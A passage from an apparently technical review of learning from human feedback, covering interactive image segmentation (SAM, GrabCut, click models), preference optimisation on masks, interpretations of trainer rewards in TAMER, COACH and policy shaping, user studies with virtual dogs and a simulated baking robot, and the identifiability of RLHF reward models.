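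When workers could say only "like this" or "not like this", the method improved the target's average rank in most comparisons, but worsened it for faces under one similarity measure and for scenes under another. In one successful search, the target moved from 833rd to 268th out of 900. The gains were more consistent when workers could name a difference, such as "shinier than this". For shoes, the target rose by an average of about 100 places in a collection of 1,000. If a worker asks for something shinier than one shoe when an even shinier one is on the screen, the target probably lies between the two.

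In terms of Bayes' rule, the method improves the likelihood by including how probable it is that someone with a given target would comment on this picture out of the eight, as well as whether the comment is true. Jeon and colleagues' treatment of demonstrations depends on similar reasoning about alternatives, but a robot has to infer which paths its teacher considered, while a search engine has a record of the pictures it showed.

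### Clicks, scribbles and boxes

Suppose the agronomist wants to measure how much of each leaf the brown rings cover. The software must then label every pixel, a task called image segmentation. The set of pixels it labels as the object, here the rings, is called a mask.

Interactive graph cuts, which Yuri Boykov and Marie-Pierre Jolly introduced in 2001, let a user scribble on parts of the object and parts of the background. The algorithm links neighbouring pixels, more strongly when their colours are similar. It also links each pixel to the labels "object" and "background", according to how well its colour matches each set of scribbles, but scribbled pixels keep the label the user gave them. It then removes the set of links with the smallest total strength that separates object from background. The scribbles therefore also affect how the algorithm labels pixels the user never marked.

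In GrabCut, from 2004, the user starts by drawing a box around the object. The method treats everything outside the box as background, estimates the colours of the object and background from that, and separates the two. It then re-estimates the colours from the result and repeats the process. The user can correct mistakes with brush strokes.

These methods learn about colours only within the current picture. Later methods use neural networks that have already learned from many pictures with known masks. Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024), in *RClicks*, trace the click-based approach to a 2016 network by Ning Xu and colleagues. Along with the image's colours, that network receives extra layers made from the clicks, which record how far each pixel is from the nearest click on the object and the nearest click on the background. A click changes the mask for one picture, but the network's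 weights change only if someone later trains it on the corrected mask.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, accepts several kinds of prompt, including points, boxes and rough masks. According to *BLO-SAM* (2024), one part of SAM encodes the image, a second encodes the prompt, and a third combines both encodings into a mask. The second part represents points and box corners by their positions, and processes rough masks with a small image network.

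Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, tested a later version of SAM on 37 data sets. They measured overlap, the number of pixels two masks share as a percentage of all the pixels covered by either. Average overlap with the known mask was 66.1% after one click, 81.3% after three and 85.1% after five, compared with 58.5%, 77.0% and 82.1% for the original SAM. Overlap is low after one click partly because the click doesn't show how far the object extends. A click on a brown ring on a leaf could mean the ring, the leaf or the whole plant.

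SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and finds every matching object. The user can draw boxes around examples and mark them as positive or negative, which amounts to relevance feedback within a picture. In a simulation, three boxes raised the main score by 21.6 points out of 100 over the phrase alone. The resulting score was 2.0 points higher than perfectly correcting individual objects would give, because the model also applied each example to similar objects. The gains stopped after about four boxes, since an example can't fix a badly drawn outline.

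Most results of this kind come from programs that generate the clicks from known masks. The usual program finds the largest error and clicks the point furthest from its edges. To see how people click, Antonov and colleagues collected 475,544 valid clicks from crowdworkers on computers and phones. Clicks after the first round depend on the mask a method has just produced, so they trained a model to imitate the crowdworkers' clicks and used it to test existing segmentation methods.

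With the more realistic clicks, reaching 90% overlap took 5% to 29% more clicks than with the usual program. The least typical patterns of click placement needed 3% to 79% more clicks than the most typical ones, depending on the method. These networks have apparently learned to rely on habits of the simulated user that real users don't share.

Segmentation models still save people a lot of work. *SAM 2* (2024) reports that annotators took 37.8 seconds per video frame when they used the original SAM on each frame separately, and 4.5 seconds with SAM 2, which carries a mask from one frame to the next.

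### A verdict on the whole mask

When a model's masks are usually good, people can simply accept or reject them. *Affordance2Action* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of a scene that a robot should handle, had people review 500 masks that each covered a single object. They accepted 76.6%, corrected 21.2% and rejected 2.2%. Review took 4.5 seconds per mask, compared with about 90 seconds to draw one from scratch. For 500 masks that each covered several objects, review took 10.4 seconds per mask, and people corrected 30.2% and rejected 4.4%.

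The simplest way to learn from these verdicts is to add the accepted masks to the training data, as Carion and colleagues did. Their annotators checked whether each mask was good enough and matched the phrase, and whether the masks covered every matching object in the picture. If any objects were missing, people added or edited masks by hand. The first phase produced 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs.

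Carion and colleagues then used the verdicts to train versions of Llama 3.2, a language model that can process pictures, to answer the same two questions. These automatic verifiers roughly doubled the rate of annotation, because people could concentrate on the difficult cases. The verifiers also improved the masks of a finished model, raising its main score from 54.0 to 61.2 with the verifier for the second question and to 62.3 with both. People scored 72.8.

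Asking two questions reveals part of the reason for a rejection, but the first question still covers both the quality of the outline and its meaning. In an example from *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026), a model given the prompt "Segment the objects currently providing thermal insulation" outlined a blanket together with the person under it. An automatic verifier accepted the outline and a human annotator rejected it. The rejection alone doesn't show whether blankets are the wrong answer or the outline is too large. The annotators also saw the verifier's suggested decision before giving their own, so anchoring may have affected them, as it may have affected the users of Daee's sliders.

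### Verdicts as rewards

*Beyond Manual Annotation* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a way to segment medical images without the expert marking any pixels. A program called a clicking agent chooses where to click and whether to label that point as object or background. The system gives the same label to all patches of the image that look similar enough to the clicked one. The expert then says whether the new mask is better or worse than the previous one, and the agent receives a reward of +1 or −1. The REINFORCE training rule makes clicks that earned +1 more likely in similar situations. The system keeps the new mask only if the expert judged it better, and later trains a separate segmentation network on the resulting masks.

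The method ran for five rounds of five clicks per image, on 1,450 images of polyps, 2,594 of skin lesions and 780 of breast ultrasound. Accuracy improved over the rounds on all three but remained lowest on ultrasound. A program compared each mask with the known one, with no expert involved, and answered "better" whenever the Dice score increased. The Dice score is twice the number of pixels the two masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes.

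This program can detect an improvement of a few pixels, which a doctor would probably miss. Zhang acknowledges that the program oversimplifies expert judgement, since experts may care more about clinically important areas than about overall overlap.

The time savings are doubtful too. Five rounds of five clicks require 25 verdicts per image. If each took 4.5 seconds, as reviewing a single-object mask did in *Affordance2Action*, an expert would spend nearly two minutes on an image, longer than the 90 seconds it took to draw a mask from scratch. Medical masks may take much longer to draw, but comparing two of them could also take longer than checking the outline of an everyday object.

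### Choosing between masks

Other systems learn from comparisons between masks. Most use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. DPO trains the model on the choices themselves, without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces an option's score with a measure of how much more probable the option has become since training began:

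score of a mask = β × log(its probability under the model now / its probability under the original model)

Training adjusts the model so that the preferred masks score higher. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of mask A and halved that of mask B. A then scores log 4, or about 1.39, higher than B, and the formula gives an 80% chance that the teacher prefers A.

In many segmentation models, the probability of a mask is the product of the probabilities of its pixel labels. When DPO compares two masks under such a model, pixels with the same label in both cancel out, so the choice between the masks provides no training signal about them. For every other pixel, DPO pushes the model towards the label in the preferred mask. If masks A and B differ in 500 pixels and A has the correct label for 400 of them, choosing A also pushes the model towards the wrong label for the other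 100.

In *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization*, Konwer, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted DPO to groups of four masks. They first trained a version of SAM on 10% of each data set, using the known masks. The model then produced four masks for each additional picture, each including every pixel whose probability exceeded a different threshold (0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6). A "virtual annotator" ranked the four by their overlap with the known mask. Training rewarded the better two and penalised the other two, with more weight on the best and the worst.

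They compared this with training on the known masks of 20% of the data. The table gives Dice scores, multiplied by 100.

| Data set | 10% with masks | 10% with masks, 10% with rankings | 20% with masks | Share of the gain that rankings achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 75.60 | 78.87 | 79.13 | 93% |
| Breast ultrasound | 73.62 | 75.88 | 81.38 | 29% |
| Abdominal CT | 74.77 | 77.69 | 79.20 | 66% |

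Rankings were nearly as good as full masks for lungs in X-rays, but much less useful for breast tumours. The way the model generated its four masks may explain the difference. They all come from the same probabilities, so each mask lies inside the next larger one, and ranking them mainly shows whether the outline should be wider or narrower. If the model gives a tumour a probability below 0.3, all four masks miss it, and no ranking can show that it's there.

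The virtual annotator also needed the known masks of the pictures it ranked. The experiment therefore shows how much the model can learn from accurate rankings, but not that doctors would provide them. Much of this work has the same problem. *MedPixel* (2026) compares candidate answers by how well their masks match the known ones. *SARFA* (2026) prefers the mask closest to the known one in its radiomic features, numerical measures that radiologists' software extracts from an image region. In *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026), the preferences come from a second model trained on a separate set of known masks. This model makes mistakes, as a human judge would, though not necessarily the same ones.

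People sometimes can't tell which of two masks is better, whereas a program that calculates overlap will almost always score one higher. For *XFlow* (2026), human readers ranked three masks of abnormalities in chest X-rays. They could declare ties and weren't told which model had produced each mask. The study used their 855 comparisons to evaluate the models, and fitted versions of the Bradley-Terry model that give ties a separate probability. In one version, a tie is most likely when the two masks are equally good. *MedPixel* avoids the least certain comparisons by discarding pairs of similar quality, as well as pairs in which even the better mask is poor.

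A choice between masks can also act as a prompt. *SPA* (2024) shows the user several representative masks for a medical image whose correct outline is uncertain. The user picks one, and the system updates its estimate of what that user prefers. This seems a better use of such choices, because two doctors may draw the same boundary differently and there may be no single correct mask to learn.

### How much a click or a verdict can tell the model

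Konwer and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 65,536 pixels each. Someone who clicks one pixel and labels it as object or background is choosing among 131,072 possible answers. Each answer can therefore give at most 17 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a mask | 2 | 1 |
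| Choosing the better of two masks | 2 | 1 |
| Choosing the best of four masks | 4 | 2 |
| Ranking four masks without ties | 24 | 4.6 |
| Clicking a pixel and labelling it | 131,072 | 17 |
| Drawing a box | about 1.08 billion | 30 |
| Labelling every pixel | 2^65,536 | 65,536 |

An answer provides the most information it can only if all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand, which is rarely the case. If people accept 76.6% of masks, as in *Affordance2Action*, a verdict of accept or reject provides 0.78 bits on average. If the model improves until they accept 95%, a verdict provides an average of 0.29 bits.

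Clicks also provide well under 17 bits. Suppose the agronomist is correcting a mask with one wrong region of 1,000 pixels, which could have been anywhere in the picture, and she clicks at random within it. About ten of the 16 bits in the click's location reflect only where in the region she happened to click, and the other six indicate where the error is. Her label adds nothing in this case, because she clicks only on mistakes and the correct label can be inferred from the one the model gave. Even so, her click provides at least six times as much information as a verdict could.

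A verdict on a proposed mask can still be a good use of an annotator's time, because it builds on what the model has already learned. She can confirm tens of thousands of pixel labels in a few seconds by accepting a good mask. A rejection, however, indicates only that some of the labels are wrong, and the model would need many more verdicts to locate an error she could have marked with a click.

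## Rewards and punishments given by human trainers

The program that rewarded the clicking agent applied one fixed rule to every mask, but people who train an agent live don't follow a fixed rule and rarely say what their positive and negative signals mean. The designer has to decide how the learning algorithm will treat those signals, and a wrong guess can make the agent unlearn good behaviour or learn something the trainer never wanted.

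### Four readings of "good"

Suppose a trainer teaches a robot dog to sit on command. After each command the dog sits or stays standing, and the trainer says "good" (+1), "bad" (−1) or nothing. The dog's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, which here is its probability of sitting.

The simplest approach passes her signals to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. One such algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every action it moves that estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

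new Q = old Q + α × (f + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

Here f is the trainer's signal, α is the step size, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. On this reading, the learner treats "good" as a reward to accumulate.

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, reads each signal as an estimate of how good the action was. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, present it as part of an effort to let people without technical skills teach agents new tasks. The system looks for the function Ĥ that best predicts all the signals so far, in the sense of making this sum as small as possible:

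sum of (Ĥ(situation, action) − signal)²

The agent then takes whichever action has the highest Ĥ. It doesn't add up future signals, so the trainer's score for an action has to reflect its consequences.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that trainers judge an action against what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions the policy would choose. If sitting is worth 1 and standing 0, a dog that sits 20% of the time has an average of 0.2, so sitting has an advantage of 0.8. For a dog that sits 95% of the time, the advantage is only 0.05. Many algorithms estimate the advantage from rewards and use it to adjust the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans),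 uses the trainer's signal f in its place:

change in θ = α × f × (gradient of π / π)

Here π is the probability the policy gave to the action just taken, θ stands for the policy's parameters, and the gradient is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more probable. If a dog's probability of sitting is a logistic function of one parameter, feedback after it sits changes that parameter by α × f × (1 − probability of sitting). With α = 1, one "good" raises the probability of sitting from 20% to 36%, or from 95% to 95.2%.

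Policy shaping treats the signal as a label that says whether the action was right. Zhang and colleagues describe a version called Advise, which assumes that the trainer's labels are correct with probability C. If she has called an action right Δ more times than wrong, the probability that it is right is:

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule applied to two candidates, "right" and "wrong", with equal starting weights. With C = 0.9, one "good" gives a probability of 0.9 that the action is right, and two give about 0.99. The agent can combine this with what it has learned from other rewards by multiplying the two probabilities for each action, then dividing by the sum of the products. Suppose that, from its own experience, the agent gives standing a probability of 0.7 and sitting 0.3, and that the trainer has praised sitting once (0.9) and never commented on standing (0.5). The combined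 probability of sitting is then 0.27/(0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.44.

### When the trainer stops praising

The trainer praises the dog for each of its first ten sits. The dog now sits every time, so she stops saying anything.

A reward maximiser has to assign a number to the trainer's silence, and the usual choice is zero. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system that counted the trainer's signals as +0.5 or −0.5 and silence as 0. With α = 0.3 and no future rewards to consider, ten praised sits bring the dog's estimate for sitting to 0.97. One sit met with silence lowers it to 0.68, and seven lower it to 0.08. If the designer also gives the dog a reward of 0.1 for saving battery power by standing, the dog now stops sitting. Without that reward, the estimate for sitting still falls towards zero, the dog's estimate for standing.

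The dog has made no mistake by its own standard, because sitting no longer brings praise. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares the dog to an animal that stops walking down a path once there is no more honey at the end of it, and contrasts it with a toddler who keeps trying to open a box after her mother has encouraged her and left the room. The trainer could prevent the unlearning by praising every sit forever, but few people would want to. A maximiser that tracked the trainer's habits closely could even learn to lapse on purpose, if lapses made her start praising again.

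In TAMER, the effect of silence depends on what the software stores. If it stores only the moments when the trainer responded, silence has no effect. If it stores silence as a zero, the estimate for sitting falls to the average of all the signals, which is 0.5 after ten praised and ten silent sits. A small reward can also lower an estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one more reward for this, and it drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered the estimate for staying still below the estimate for moving.

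In COACH, a trainer's silence counts as a signal of zero, which makes the whole update zero, so the dog keeps sitting. A trainer whose praise follows the advantage of sitting will stop praising once the dog has learned, because that advantage shrinks towards zero as the dog comes to sit every time.

Silence adds no labels in Advise either, so the dog remains as confident that sitting is right as it was after ten praises. Some related methods do try to learn from silence, because trainers differ in how they use it. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Robert Loftin and others, who found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. Silence suggests a mistake with the first kind of trainer and a correct action with the second. If a method has inferred that the dog's trainer praises 90% of correct actions and scolds 50% of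 wrong ones, silence is five times as probable after a wrong action (50%) as after a correct one (10%). Each silent sit then divides the odds that sitting is right by five. Enough silent sits would lead the dog to believe that sitting is wrong, unless the method allows for a trainer who changes her habits as the dog improves. Designers can also set the meaning of silence in advance. In another study that Zhang and colleagues describe, the experimenters told trainers that the agent would take silence as approval, or as disapproval, and the agent did well when its interpretation matched the instructions.

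### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

The first reading assumes that people's signals work like the rewards in a game. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this with 18 people who trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game. Sophie had to learn to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game had about 10,000 possible states, and Sophie could take two to seven actions in each. She used ordinary Q-learning. At any moment a participant could send a signal between −1 and +1 with the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the signal was about it. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone afterwards. All but one succeeded in teaching her.

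Participants had been told that the signals were feedback, but many used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Eight people attached fewer than half of their object-specific signals to the object Sophie had just used. Thomaz and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 participants gave positive signals about an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Leaving these objects there is not a step in baking a cake, so the signals could only be suggestions to pick them up.

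The algorithm ignored which object a participant had clicked and credited every signal to what Sophie had already done. If Sophie had just put the eggs back on the shelf and a participant praised the bowl, Q-learning would raise its estimate of the value of putting the eggs back.

On average, 69.8% of participants' signals were positive. Most participants favoured positive signals even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. In interviews, some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues offer a second explanation. Sophie didn't visibly react to negative signals, so people may have concluded that she was ignoring them.

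This bias is a problem if the learner maximises reward. Participants gave 0.77 signals per action on average. If every signal had been at full strength, Sophie would have earned about 0.3 per action just by continuing to act. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* mentions a penalty of only 0.04 for every unfinished step, meant to encourage efficiency. Most participants succeeded anyway, so treating feedback as reward doesn't always fail. This may be partly because Sophie gave little weight to distant rewards. With γ = 0.75, a reward ten steps away counted for about 6% of its value.

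Thomaz and Breazeal then redesigned the game to give guidance its own channel. The trainer could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it. Sophie paused before each action, and if a square appeared, she chose only among actions that involved that object. The ordinary signal still updated her estimates after the action. During the pause, she looked for one second at the object of each action she was considering, so a long pause showed the trainer that she was uncertain.

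*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reports a second user study, in which guidance significantly improved Sophie's learning on several measures. The follow-up work grew to 200 people, and *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006) adds that showing trainers more of what the learner was doing improved their teaching. It also reports that learning was more efficient and robust when the learner interpreted positive and negative signals differently, rather than as exact opposites.

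### Praise that leads in circles

In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed a task in which a reward maximiser and a learner that reads signals as messages need different feedback. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles. It should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, without entering the garden on the other four tiles.

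Rewarding every correct step and punishing every wrong one is the obvious way to teach this, but it can reward the dog more for walking in a circle than for entering the house. Suppose each correct step earns +1 and each wrong one −1, and leaving the garden counts as correct. When the dog is one step from the house, entering earns +1 and ends the round. If it instead steps down into the garden (−1), left onto the path (+1), up (+1) and right (+1), it returns to where it started with a net reward of 2. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle.

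Whether the dog gains by taking the loop depends on γ. With γ = 0.9, one lap followed by entering the house is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 2.1, compared with 1 for going straight in. With γ = 0.5, the same detour is worth slightly less than zero. A trainer who expected the dog to maximise reward could remove the incentive to loop by rewarding only the last step or by punishing the dog more severely for going into the garden.

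In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each watched 24 different dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move on the grid. They responded to each move on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Afterwards they judged whether a dog would accept certain mixtures of punishment and reward. For example, 35 of them thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. By their own judgments of what dogs like, 36 participants had created at least one loop that gave the dog a net reward. A six-step loop through the garden gave the dog +1.20 on average.

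*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues on the same data, found only one participant whose feedback suited a reward maximiser. The results don't quite fit the communication hypothesis either. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but 16 others rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even away from the house. An agent that treats every signal as a label for the action would learn from the second group that walking backwards is right. That group may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, which is sensible if the learner can tell the two lessons apart.

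Another possible explanation for the loops is that people didn't foresee them. They answered the questions about dogs' preferences only after training, and few people would work out the net reward from a six-step detour while judging single moves. But in an experiment described in *Social is special*, some of the virtual dogs did maximise reward. Their trainers could see them turn back along the path to collect more of it, yet went on rewarding the same steps, which lack of foresight can't fully explain. People also seem to interpret other people's punishments as messages. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, as long as the harmless ones communicate something.

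Ho and colleagues then asked whether trainers remove the loops as a learner improves. In one experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "game days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of their feedback, though none of them rated it completely unresponsive. On the last day it walked the six-step loop and still received an average net reward of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. Its average net reward for the loop was 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero.

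Rewards for the steps before the last one fell by about 0.05 a day in the longer version and were still about 0.4 at the end. Trainers seem to reduce their praise slowly once a learner has mastered a task. In the kitchen game, by contrast, the number of signals per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. The two results are compatible if people increase their feedback while they see progress and reduce it when there is nothing left to correct.

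### Feedback that depends on what the learner did before

Fading praise is only weak evidence that trainers judge an agent against its usual behaviour, because the trainers may just be getting tired. MacGlashan and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by testing whether the same action could earn praise from some people and punishment from others. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. The experimenters told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows participants' ratings of its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50, next to the sign the advantage should have.

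| Earlier behaviour | Average rating | Median rating | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

The first step was identical in all three groups, yet its rating changed sign. TAMER and policy shaping assume that feedback depends only on the action, so they can't explain this change. Tiredness can't explain it either.

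COACH's assumption doesn't fit the results perfectly, though. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing what its policy predicts, so the advantage is zero, but participants clearly punished it. They punished it at least as much as a good dog that had got worse, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants may have expected the dog to have learned from two rounds of training and been disappointed when it hadn't. If so, they were comparing it with the progress they expected, and a trainer's expectations are harder to estimate than an agent's policy.

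Even so, judging behaviour against a standard that rises as the dog improves can be a good way to teach. Suppose that crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. For a dog that nearly always crosses the green tiles, the detour has an advantage of about 6 and earns praise. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, the same detour has an advantage of about −4 and earns punishment. The trainer can therefore reward each improvement without waiting for the dog to discover the best route by chance. However, a learner that averages her signals over the whole session would treat the praise and punishment for the detour as contradictory.

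MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to an event, so the software applied each signal to what the robot was doing 0.2 seconds earlier. It also kept a fading record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one signal could affect a whole sequence. For signals of +1 and −1, the weight of an earlier action halved about every half second. For +4, the weight took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could reward almost everything the robot had done in the session.

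The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The first three were following a ball, backing away from it and keeping a certain distance from it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach a ball and then turn away, and to do the same with a cylinder. When the trainer then put out both objects, the robot travelled back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single reward of +4 when it arrived. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned only the first three behaviours, and it tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones.

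This demonstration did not measure how well people can train robots. The trainer was a co-author of the paper who knew how COACH would respond, and the team had built the robot's visual features by hand for these two objects. Zhang and colleagues also note that in simulations, each method's success depended on whether the simulated trainer gave the kind of feedback the method assumed. COACH did well with a trainer who deliberately used diminishing praise, and might do worse with one who praises any step on the path.

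### Live feedback for deep networks

Two later projects replaced the hand-built features with deep neural networks that learn from images. One of them, Deep TAMER, learned to play the Atari game *Bowling*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trained agents outperformed their trainers, so people can apparently recognise better play than they can produce.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to the three-dimensional game world of *Minecraft*. Its agents learned tasks from raw pixels with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. This is very little data for a deep network, and the method reduces the feedback it needs in two ways. Part of the network first learns to compress and reconstruct game images without human involvement and then stays fixed, so the trainer's signals only have to adjust the layers that choose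 actions. The system also stores each signal with the actions that led up to it and reuses these records many times.

Reusing old feedback is a problem for a method based on the advantage. A trainer who said "good" five minutes ago was comparing the action with the agent's policy at that time, which may be quite different from its present one. Arumugam and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying each stored action's contribution to the update by the action's probability under the present policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the agent took an action with probability 0.2 when the trainer praised it and would now take it with probability 0.8, the contribution counts four times as much. This corrects for how often the agent takes the action but leaves the feedback unchanged, even though, under COACH's assumption, the trainer would now give the same action much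 weaker praise or none.

Arumugam and colleagues also made the agent always take its most probable action, although the theory behind their correction requires it to choose at random according to its policy. They accepted this mismatch because when an agent keeps switching between actions, a trainer can't easily judge it or see whether her last signal had any effect. Comparing recorded clips avoids this problem because the person doesn't have to respond while the agent is moving.

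## What pairwise preferences determine and what they leave open

The standard way to train a language model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases. First, developers train a language model to imitate good answers. Next, this model writes two answers to each prompt, annotators pick the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answers that score highly more probable.

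Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise this loss, added up over all the comparisons:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)))]

The expression in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

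The last phase looks for the policy that maximises:

average score − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β here sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the language model's answers close to the kind the reward model scores accurately. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 80%, and A scores one point higher. With β = 0.5, the probability of A rises to 65%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.98%, so when β is small, a small error in the scores can have a large effect on what the model writes.

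Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reverses this formula to calculate an answer's score from how much more probable training has made the answer. The reversed formula also contains a term that is impractical to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or improved on reinforcement learning in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and most of its limitations.

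Developers today may use comparisons that other people collected long ago. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, includes an RLHF stage that used no new human judgements. The developers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons, but didn't train on its choices. Instead, they scored their model's answers with an existing open reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. They warn that the scores are unbounded and that a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) adds that language models acting as judges often make the choices in preference data.

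### What a set of comparisons contains

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that scores exist. For each prompt and pair of answers, a set of comparisons gives the probability that one answer beats the other. They call this the conditional preference distribution.

Scores can reproduce these probabilities only if the odds are consistent with each other. Suppose annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds depend on the difference between two scores. The difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so the odds multiply, and scores that match the first two results imply odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. If annotators prefer A to C by only 3 to 1, no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

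Scores are guaranteed to fit the preferences if, for each prompt, the developer independently draws the chosen answer from one source and the rejected answer from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. Developers break this independence when they create the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating that as a sign that the score model may not fit.

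When no scores can reproduce the data, the fit converges to the closest probabilities that scores can produce. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. In the example above, annotators preferred A to B 67% of the time, B to C 75% and A to C 75%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives 62%, 70% and 80%. If annotators had compared A with C far more often than the other pairs, the fit would be closer to 75% for that pair and further from the data on the other two.

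Pukdee and colleagues tested this with two simulated data sets, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one that did not. The same set of scores, ranging from −1 to 1, was the closest fit for both. After 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned scores was below 0.1 for both. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the data that followed the model and 6.6 for the data that did not. More data would not have eliminated the larger error, because no set of scores could produce the right probabilities. A developer who checked only whether the scores had stabilized would not notice this problem.

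The weighting also makes the fit depend heavily on which pairs the developer collected. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets, then tested all of them on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback was correct for 82.2% of pairs. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, were correct for 74.0% and 74.8%. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for this test, so the figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

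### What unlimited comparisons would settle

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. The overall level of a reward model's scores is not identifiable from comparisons. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so the predicted choices stay the same.

Rafailov and colleagues show that this doesn't affect the best policy under the RLHF objective, but it does matter if someone reads the scores as grades or compares them across prompts. In *Rufus-Air*, the reward model gave high scores to both answers in the pairs from one data set, which also had by far the longest answers. The annotators' choices within those pairs could not show whether both answers deserved high scores.

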